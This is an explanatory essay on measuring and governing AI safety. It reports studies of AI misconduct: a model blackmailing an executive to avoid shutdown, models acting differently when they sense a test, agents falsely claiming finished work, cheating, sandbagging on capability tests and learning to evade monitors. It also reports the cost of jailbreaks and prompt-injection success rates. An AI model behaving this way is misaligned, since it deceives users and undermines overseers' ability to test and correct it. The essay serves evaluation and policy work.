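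An average score is even less informative about rare events than a count of failures. Suppose one agent scores 90 points on every task, while another scores 95 on 9,999 tasks and deletes a company's database on the 10,000th. The second agent has the higher average unless the benchmark subtracts about 50,000 points for deleting the database. A benchmark that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure would score the deleted database the same as a task failed because of a typing error.

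Knowing a model's exact failure rate would not show whether it was safe enough, even if that rate was half its nearest rival's. One failure in 2,000 tasks is probably acceptable if it means a misfiled email, but not if it means a fatal dose of a drug.

### When the model can tell that it is being tested

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. That assumption may fail if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The gridworld agents that could see whether a supervisor was present had a simple form of this ability. A language model has subtler clues, such as an invented company with a bland name or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave.

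Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Across pairs of one test item and one item from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test item the higher probability 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. Models were better at spotting tests of agents than tests in ordinary chat. These models are now well over a year old, and more capable ones are probably better at spotting tests.

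A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In an experiment reported by Lynch and colleagues in 2025, models working for a fictional company learned from its emails that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was being tested. A model's stated beliefs may not drive its actions, so these figures alone can't establish that awareness caused the difference.

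OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found better evidence of a causal effect later that year. They trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often included the possibility that it was being tested. The model took fewer covert actions when the researchers altered that reasoning to make it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware, so they couldn't rule out that awareness caused part of the improvement.

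The effect on a published number could be large. Suppose that a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it classifies a task as real and never when it classifies it as a test. If it classifies 80% of tests correctly, evaluators will measure a rate of 1%. If it also misclassifies 10% of real tasks as tests, its rate in use will be 4.5%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the evaluators more confident in the 1% figure without bringing it closer to 4.5%.

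Asking models to behave the same whether or not they are observed doesn't solve the problem, because checking that they do requires another test. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, including evaluation awareness, on which the models averaged 4.83 out of 5. They say this average, one of the highest in the study, could mean either that current models handle the issue well or that the scenarios were too easy.

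Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The models in Vending-Bench knew that they were in a simulation, and lying to an imaginary supplier harms nobody. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argued that the results should not be dismissed for this reason, because nobody has yet shown that current models can tell a game from real life, as people usually can.

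## Leaderboards that rank safety directly

In the second half of 2026, several organisations began to rank models by how they behave or how well their safeguards hold. Arena publishes two of these leaderboards, one for agents' conduct in ordinary users' sessions and one for their responses to dangerous requests. Both are separate from Agent Arena's main ranking, which measures how useful agents are.

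### How Agent Arena works

A user of Agent Arena gives one agent a job, and Arena randomly chooses which model runs the agent. Arena treats an agent as a set of parts, including the main model, the tools, the standing instructions and the harness. At the launch in June 2026 it varied only the main model, which decides what tools to call, but it plans to vary more parts over time. Because the model is assigned at random, a difference in results between two models comes from the models or from chance.

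Records of real work are hard to use for comparing models, because the models may have been given different tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, in which an agent makes its work look more successful than it was, in 1.8% of real coding sessions. The paper warns against using its figures to compare models, because each model had worked on a different, non-random part of the data. For example, if programmers save their hardest jobs for the best model, that model can easily look worse than the others.

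At launch, Arena took five signals from the sessions:

- whether the user clicked to approve or disapprove the result
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out
- how quickly it recovered when a command it had typed failed
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist

For each signal, Arena estimates:

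effect of a model = average result in its sessions − average result across all models, counting each model equally

If users approve 70% of one model's tasks and the average for all models is 60%, the effect is 10 percentage points. Arena gives recent sessions more weight and averages the five effects into a figure it calls net improvement.

In Arena's agent ranking for 5–11 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting came first, with a net improvement of 15.53%, plus or minus 4.63. Its effect was 36.78% on praise, 17.29% on approval and 8.2% on accepting corrections. If the five signals count equally, praise accounts for nearly half of the net improvement, so this ranking also depends heavily on how pleased users are.

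Net improvement, like an arena score, is relative to the other models. A later chart, Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, put the same version of Claude Opus 5.5 at 20.35%. More sessions or a different set of competitors could explain the rise without any change in the model.

Arena revised the method on 18 November and introduced an index with scores in the familiar range of 1,000 to 1,500. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models on 1,064,228 sessions. It listed four signals: task completion, praise, response to corrections, and reliability with typed commands. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 was eight points ahead of it on task completion. None of the four signals directly measures whether an agent did something without permission, which Arena covers in a separate alignment leaderboard.

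### Conduct in 90,000 sessions

Arena introduced its Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, comparing 27 models across about 90,000 real sessions. User approval is a poor measure of alignment. If an agent runs no checks but claims to have run them all, the user will probably be satisfied, and may praise the agent, because she doesn't know the claim is false.

It isn't always obvious whether deleting a file was unauthorised. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder may want duplicates removed but not old drafts, and whoever grades the session has to infer those limits from a few words.

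False claims of completion are easier to establish, because the session records every command. If an agent reports that the tests passed and the record contains no test run, the report is false. If a test ran but missed a fault, the agent may have believed what it said. The record can also expose false attributions, such as a claim that the user approved a change she never mentioned. When Arena launched the agent ranking in June, it had already noticed agents presenting unfinished work as complete, which it called "bluffing". Bluffing was rarer than openly leaving part of a job undone, but more consequential.

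According to Arena, alignment improved from one generation of models to the next, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. In the agent ranking for the same month, two settings of Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first and second, GPT-6.1 Sol was sixth, and Grok 4.7 was outside the top ten. Three models are too few for a rank correlation, but Grok 4.7's results show that an agent can score well on conduct without being among the most useful.

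Small differences on such an index may be due to chance. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model had about 3,300. A model with a 1.8% failure rate would fail in about 60 of them, and at that rate two models would have to differ by more than about 0.6 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### Do the safest agents also do the best work?

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is identical, −1 if it is reversed, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. For n models without ties:

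rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in place) / (n × (n² − 1))

Princeton University publishes agents' accuracy beside a safety score that falls when they produce harmful content or break a policy. In its *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, where agents handle airline customers' requests, the accuracy and safety rankings of 11 agents have a correlation of about 0.85. That is very high, but following the airline's policy is part of the task, so an agent that gives a forbidden refund breaks a rule and usually fails the task as well.

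The link between safety and task success is much weaker in Princeton's *Safety on GAIA*, which uses general research questions. The safest agent solved 28.1% of the tasks, and the third safest solved 74.7%. The correlation for the 12 safest agents is 0.13, but nine of them have safety scores that round to a perfect 1.00, so their order means little.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table lists newer models' cheating rates, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, beside their Arena coding scores.

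| Model | Arena Coding Index, 22 November | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,327 | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1,258 | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1,229 | 18.6% |

Among these six leading models, the correlation between coding score and honesty is 0.13, so the coding order barely predicts which ones cheat. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and neither is in the Coding Index's top 15. If both rank below the six, including them raises the correlation to about 0.6. Six or eight models are too few to settle the question, but it is plausible that weak models often behave worse than strong ones and that a buyer choosing among the leaders can learn little about their conduct from their capability.

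Safety rankings also disagree. Grok 4.7 was near the top of Arena's Alignment Index but cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Grok had a 78% probability of cheating on CheatBench, a test from CAIS, compared with 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the best model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second on CheatBench with 39%, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's test. The tests may have covered different versions of some models, but the differences between their tasks probably matter more. Most ordinary sessions give an agent little reason to cheat, while a cheating test is designed to tempt it, so a model could be fairly trustworthy in everyday work and still take nearly every shortcut it finds.

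### 735 dangerous requests, five times each

Arena's agent safety board, released as a preview on 3 December 2026, measures what agents do when users themselves make harmful requests. Arena started with 180,000 real conversations and selected 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no internet connection or real accounts. Other AI models then judged whether the agent had actually helped.

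On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate, 3.6%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest, 44.2%. The gap between the two lowest rates is probably real, since it exceeds the margin of error even if each request counts as a single trial. The agents complied more often with requests for fraud (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%).

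Asking five times raised the average share of requests that succeeded at least once to 28.8%. That is a large increase, but much less than independent runs would produce:

chance of at least one success in five = 1 − 0.85^5 = 56%

Part of the difference arises because the 15% is an average over very different models, and five tries add little when a model almost always refuses or almost always complies. But there is also a difference within a single model. M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs. If its runs were independent, it would have complied at least once with 95% of requests, but the actual figure was 68.3%.

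M3.1 Flash's failures therefore cluster on certain requests. It refused or failed to help with about 32% of the requests in all five runs. The remaining requests succeeded in an average of 3.2 runs out of five. The per-run success rate of 44.2% averages these two groups together, so it doesn't describe either one well.

Repeating a request therefore helps an attacker, but often less than the usual formula predicts, and asking for the same thing in a different way may work better. The clustering also helps the developer, who can look for what the successful requests have in common.

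Agents complied far more often when they began by using a tool (26.9% of runs) than when they began by writing a reply (2.1%). Many of those first replies were presumably refusals, so making every agent write something before it acts might not reduce compliance. In 29.5% of cases, an agent took some action before eventually refusing, which could do harm if the accounts were real.

### $58 or more than $14,200

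Most of the people who typed Arena's 735 requests were probably not skilled attackers. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimated what it would cost a skilled, determined attacker to find a universal jailbreak. This is a reusable way past a model's safeguards that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The table gives the results from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

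| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58, or $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, so above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, so above $14,200 |

A teenager could afford the amounts in the first two rows. Even $14,200 wouldn't deter a well-funded criminal group, but that figure is only a lower bound because the search on those two models never succeeded.

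FAR.AI calls its figures optimistic because they assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The figures also cover only the cost of discovering a jailbreak. If the person who finds one publishes it, everyone else can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. A company choosing a model for its staff can pick the top-ranked one and ignore the rest, but public safety depends more on the least protected model that attackers can reach, provided it is capable enough to help them. Two models with excellent safeguards do little to protect the public if attackers can get the same answer from a similar model for $58.

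### Who grades, and what they look for

Arena's safety board covers 55,125 runs, too many for people to read closely, so it has to use automated graders. These graders will make mistakes, and Arena's own research found that AI judges favour their own answers. Grading errors could easily reorder models a point or two apart, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between 3.6% and 44.2%.

The graders' question also mixes willingness with ability. A weak model that tries to write a phishing kit and fails hasn't helped, so it may look as safe as one that refused. Inkling 2 Small, the safest on the board, did badly on ARC-AGI-3 but well on the version without games, so its low rate may well reflect real refusals.

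The choice of harms is narrow too. Agents can do damage in many ways outside Arena's three categories, such as leaking a customer's details in an otherwise helpful email. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that deliberately covers only harms almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where much depends on context. Leaving these out makes the answers easier to grade, but a bank might care most about privacy. Artificial Analysis chose the harms with industry partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, which develop models themselves. These partners know what companies worry about, but people outside the industry might have chosen differently.

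### Ordinary requests and determined attackers

HarmBench, an older test with 400 items, originally combined harmful requests with 16 methods of attack. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the requests without the attacks. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* now marks the test as saturated, meaning the scores are too close to the limit to separate models. Near-perfect scores on plain requests are weak evidence of resistance to attack, because a model that refuses a plain request may still comply with a disguised one.

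Public competitions come closer to real attacks. In one that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past models' safeguards, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break. Only 0.3% of attempts against it succeeded, but that is still roughly 650 successes if its share of the attempts was about average. About three quarters of the participants never broke any model, so skill evidently matters, and the average success rate understates what the best attackers can do.

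Attackers can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will open while working for someone else. iAfrica reports that, within 15 attacks, Gray Swan compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A leaderboard that tests only requests from users would miss this difference, because the attack doesn't come from the user.

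### Sandboxes and missing models

A sandbox with no internet connection keeps a test from harming anyone, but it also limits what the test can show. Nobody answers the scam email or argues with the agent after a refusal, and a model may notice that the situation is artificial and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well because they suspected a test. It also reports that models that scored better on the test tended to behave better in real use. This supports using tests to compare models, but it doesn't show that a model with a 3.6% failure rate in a sandbox would fail at the same rate in real use.

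Arena's board also covers only 15 open models, so first place means only the safest of those. Arena plans to test closed models in the same way, and the comparison will then depend on which safeguards stay switched on. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally, without separate safety filters, because a motivated attacker could do the same. This is the right choice for estimating misuse, but a hospital that adds its own filters to an open model would learn less from the results about the system it intends to run.

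### Training for the index

Once customers notice a safety ranking, developers have a reason to raise their place on it. The crudest way is to refuse more. A ranking that counts only compliance with dangerous requests would put a model that refused everything in first place. The Safety Index guards against this by averaging two rates, with more weight on refusals:

score = w × share of harmful requests refused + (1 − w) × share of harmless requests answered

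If w were two thirds, a model that refused everything would score 67%, and one that refused 95% of harmful requests while answering 95% of harmless ones would score 95%. The index would still rank a somewhat overcautious model above a somewhat careless one, which is reasonable for the severe harms it covers.

Developers can also train on requests like those in the test. This may teach a model to refuse to help with fraud in general, which benefits users and potential victims, or only to recognise a few hundred familiar prompts, which improves nothing but the score. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, although outsiders then can't check them.

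Training against a monitor carries a further risk. Mantas Mazeika, who helped develop CheatBench, told IT Brew that models may inadvertently learn to evade monitoring when evasion is the most efficient way to earn reward. A model that learned this would also rank higher on any leaderboard whose monitor failed to detect the hidden misbehavior.

### Why the boards are still worth having

Most public information about a model's safety comes from the company that made it, which often compares it with its own previous model. Independent tests under common conditions let outsiders compare companies directly. The gaps between models on these tests are also far larger than those at the top of a capability ranking. Grading errors might move a model several places on Arena's safety board, but they are unlikely to reverse a twelvefold difference in compliance or close the gap between a safeguard broken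 for $58 and one that survived the whole search.

Compliance rates are also meaningful without comparison to other models, unlike arena scores, which have no fixed zero. A rate of 44.2% would be alarming even if every other model were worse. Low rates need more careful interpretation, since 3.6% still amounts to 36 harmful responses per 1,000 such requests.

Developers can also use failures in the results to decide what to repair. Along with its ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that any leading model should withstand. Meeting the standard doesn't certify a model as secure. But according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness found belonged to a known class of attack, and other developers were already using defences against those attacks.

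## What permission to deploy a model rests on

A company can use a safety ranking to see which model misbehaves least and which faults its developer should fix. Someone still has to decide whether to use the model and take responsibility for what happens. That decision covers one system, including its harness and safeguards, doing one job under stated conditions. A change to any of these requires a new decision.

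Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers' 20,000 invoices a month. Before she approves this, the finance director needs five things:

1. a list of hazards, such as paying a forged invoice or paying a real one twice
2. a limit on the risk the company accepts, which she sets at two wrong payments a month
3. test results showing that the agent and its safeguards together stay within that limit
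4. monitoring that would reveal a rise in errors after the launch
5. a named person with the power to switch the agent off, and staff who can pay the invoices without it

The best agent on the market gets one invoice in 5,000 wrong. Working alone, it would make four wrong payments a month, twice the limit. A weaker agent gets one in 2,000 wrong, or ten a month, but a clerk who reviews every payment and catches nine errors in ten would reduce that to one. The director can approve the weaker agent with the clerk, but should refuse the stronger agent working alone. Using the stronger agent with the clerk would be better than either option, so the decision should depend on both the agent's capability and the review of its work.

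Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on how it releases the model. OpenAI could undo its flattering GPT-4o update in about a day because it ran the model itself and still had the old version. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it needs stronger evidence before release.

### Approval for one use

Medical regulators already tie approval to a particular use. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of this damage, and named the camera clinics had to use. It excluded pregnant patients because the damage can worsen very quickly in pregnancy and the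 program was not intended to assess rapidly worsening cases.

The evidence came from a trial with 900 people at ten primary care sites. The trial's plan, set in advance, required the program to detect more than 85% of cases and correctly clear more than 82.5% of people without the disease. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. It missed about one case in eight. The FDA accepted this for a screening test that patients repeat, at a time when many people with diabetes were not having their eyes examined. A program with a higher score on a public collection of retinal photographs would still have needed its own trial, with clinic staff taking the pictures.

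The FDA also lets a manufacturer describe planned software updates in advance, along with the tests each must pass, and then make them without a new application. Such a plan does not cover an update that changes the software's intended use.

This system is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer can't list everything people will do with it. The same model may draft a hospital's letters and debug a bank's software. Rules for releasing such models therefore concentrate on a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, and leave the hospital and the bank to judge their own uses.

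### Release rules at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have written rules for severe risks. Under all three sets of rules, the company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and the results affect how much more evidence it needs to deploy the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit steps. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and it defines two levels of capability in each area. A High model could make an existing route to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open a new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also while it develops a Critical model. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

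The rules came into play in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Those results would have been good news on a leaderboard, but under the framework they gave OpenAI more to prove. People were using GPT-6 Astra by October, so OpenAI must have concluded either that the model was below the Critical level or that its safeguards were adequate.

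Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, an internal body must approve a safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company still largely decides for itself whether that argument is good enough. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) found that the latest version improved the security standards and added new capability levels, but that its governance section was thin.

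Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic used to allow a model's release if its capabilities were far enough below the danger thresholds. If they had passed a threshold, Anthropic could still release the model once it had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes regular Risk Reports, in which it argues from all the evidence together how much risk its models pose, and the policy provides for outside reviewers. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in the newsletter thezvi, the reports appear every three to six months, and senior executives, the board and a trust that helps choose the board can each veto a big advance in capability. But Anthropic can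 change the policy at any time, and thezvi calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A fixed threshold can turn out to be in the wrong place, forcing the company to stop for no good reason. However, a flexible argument is easier to distort when the people making it want to launch and the launch date is near.

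These rules take into account other companies' models, but not a model's place on a leaderboard. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The reasoning is that another dangerous model adds little harm if attackers can already get one elsewhere. This is sound for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, all of their standards fall to the level of the least careful company.

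### What the law requires before and after release

The European Union and some US states have turned parts of these voluntary rules into legal duties. The table covers the main laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce severe risks, protect it from theft | Keep assessing the risks and report serious incidents |
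| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |

The EU and California single out models for regulation mainly by the computation used to train them, although a benchmark result can also trigger duties in the EU. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's threshold is 10^26. Training computation is a rough guide to capability, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

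None of these laws requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model, as medical device makers must. California's law mostly requires developers to publish their practices and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks, and the Commission can make them restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. In both places, the authorities usually act after release.

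The laws have still affected what companies assess. In April 2025 OpenAI removed political persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through its terms of service. In May 2026 it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. This framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and weapons, and a step for deciding whether each risk is acceptable.

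### Too weak to do the harm

Capability results can support a safety claim when they show that a model is too weak to do a particular kind of harm. A model that can't carry out an essential step of a biological attack can't do so for a malicious user or on its own initiative, so its safeguards and its propensity to attempt such an attack hardly matter for that harm.

A low score alone doesn't show that a model is incapable of causing a particular harm. A low arena rank is no evidence of this, because every model in the arena may be dangerous. The evaluator has to identify a step that the harm requires, then test the model on that step or on something easier. The model must be tested with a good harness, many attempts and refusals disabled, because an attacker may have all three. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that the wrong harness can make a capable model look much weaker than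 it is. The evaluator should also leave a margin for tools that someone might build after release.

Companies have relied on this argument a good deal. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. METR accepted the conclusion because other evidence also indicated that the model was not capable enough.

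METR's next review was less reassuring. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

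Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed during Anthropic's check. The veto probably did little harm here, since the published result was unflattering, but readers can't know about reviews that a company has blocked.

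A company that agrees with METR's conclusion may not be able to rely on it for long. If the July models were safe mainly because they were weak, their safety is almost no evidence that a stronger model is safe.

### Why the argument fades

Suppose that a harm requires work that would take an expert 160 hours, and that the best model can manage tasks of 10 hours. The model is four doublings short. If the length of task it can manage doubles every four months, the margin lasts 16 months. If progress becomes twice as fast, the margin lasts eight months, in which Anthropic would publish one or two more Risk Reports at its usual pace.

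Although these figures are invented, the acceleration is real. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes an analysis in which METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and studied internal data the company provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR's staff disagreed about some of this, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates.

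METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much more internal information than the October review. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The argument that a model is too weak to do harm stops holding at different times for different harms. For cyberattacks, it had largely stopped holding by the summer of 2026, as OpenAI's announcement about Astra shows. Once a model can do the dangerous work, its developer has to show that the model won't choose to do it, or that safeguards will stop the model and its users. Both are harder to show than weakness, because testers can establish weakness by finding something the model can't do even with people's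 help, but to test safeguards they have to anticipate everything that attackers might try.

The tests also get less informative once models start passing them. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task will almost certainly fail the real one, but passing the easy version doesn't show that a model can do the real task. Evaluators then need harder tests, which cost more and take longer, just as models are arriving faster.

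### A model that fails on purpose

The low-capability argument also depends on the model performing as well as it can on the tests. A model that could recognise a test of dangerous capability might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators would then mistake a capable, deceptive model for a weak one that posed little risk.

According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 records from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests and had a model look for signs of sandbagging or refusal. The check relies heavily on Opus 4.6 writing down, at least occasionally, that it is holding back. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it, but thezvi replied that this might stop being true exactly when the danger became serious.

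A clean result from such a check is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of records. If a model held back in 10% of the tests but revealed this in only 1% of those, about one record in 1,000 would show it. There would then be a 37% chance that a random sample of 1,000 records contained no sign of it.

Training is a stronger check for sandbagging. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues made models that performed badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. The method was less reliable without good demonstrations, which may be unavailable if the model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people who would write them. It will therefore probably become less reliable as models overtake the experts who test them. Models in ordinary development may never sandbag, and the evidence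 so far doesn't show that sandbagging is common. But a developer who argues that a model is safe to deploy because it lacks dangerous abilities still has to rule sandbagging out. This is mostly unnecessary if the argument rests on good safeguards instead.

### First on the index and closed to the public

When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, the model led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 59 points, but very few people could use it. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model* quotes a post in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced both the first place and the restricted access. *Google En Güçlü Yapay Zekasını Herkese Açmıyor* (2026), from the Turkish technology site Tamindir, reports that the model was also first in Arena's text ranking, with 1528 points.

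Google first gave access to Gemini 4 Carbon to some of the cybersecurity teams in its Fairwind Program. According to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026), Google was still testing its safeguards. Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores* lists the programme's conditions. Partner organisations must use phishing-resistant logins, record each employee's use and carry out background checks. They may not pass on their access or create malware. The programme has more than 650 partners, including governments, hospitals and banks. Google also said it had taken part in voluntary testing with the US government before the launch.

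The restriction is more likely to be due to Carbon's skill at hacking than to its general score. Claude Opus 5.5 was one point behind on the index, and the public could already use it. With its safeguards switched off, Carbon solved 54.8% of the tasks in ExploitGym, compared with 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, the next best. Switching off the safeguards was the right way to measure ability, but the score therefore didn't measure how well they worked. The result showed defenders that Carbon could be useful to them and gave Google a reason to keep the model from everyone else.

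Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available* (2026) reported that subscribers to Google's most expensive plan and paying developers could use Carbon by 11 November. Carbon was not ready for the public at launch, even though its score put it first. Google opened access two weeks later, after promising to collect feedback and adjust the safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check what it adjusted. Diario TI noted at the launch that Google had published no safety report specific to Carbon and had linked to one for the whole Gemini 4 family.

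According to Amodei, as reported in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic had models of the Claude Mythos class in February 2026 but opened them to the public only in June, once it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, a limited group of partners used them for defence. He thinks Anthropic lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting.

Mythos was withheld because it could find exploitable flaws in every major operating system and browser, so the results could have been disastrous if it occasionally failed to refuse a harmful request. It wasn't withheld for bad behaviour. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, it made fewer overeager mistakes than any earlier Claude model and was very good at refusing harmful requests. A model can thus be near the top on both capability and conduct and still be unfit for general release.

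### Who should be able to say no

In these cases the developer chose to wait, and another developer might not. Amodei wants the US government to be able to refuse. By his account, he first called for a power to block releases in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and he proposed legislation on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which attack him from the left and the right, give much the same list:

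- risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally
- tests by government agencies or organisations they license, with government power to block both release and internal use
- independent evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor
- safety standards that a company must meet before it goes further

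Including internal use is important because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own tests, and a rule that applied only to public release would not have prevented the attack. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

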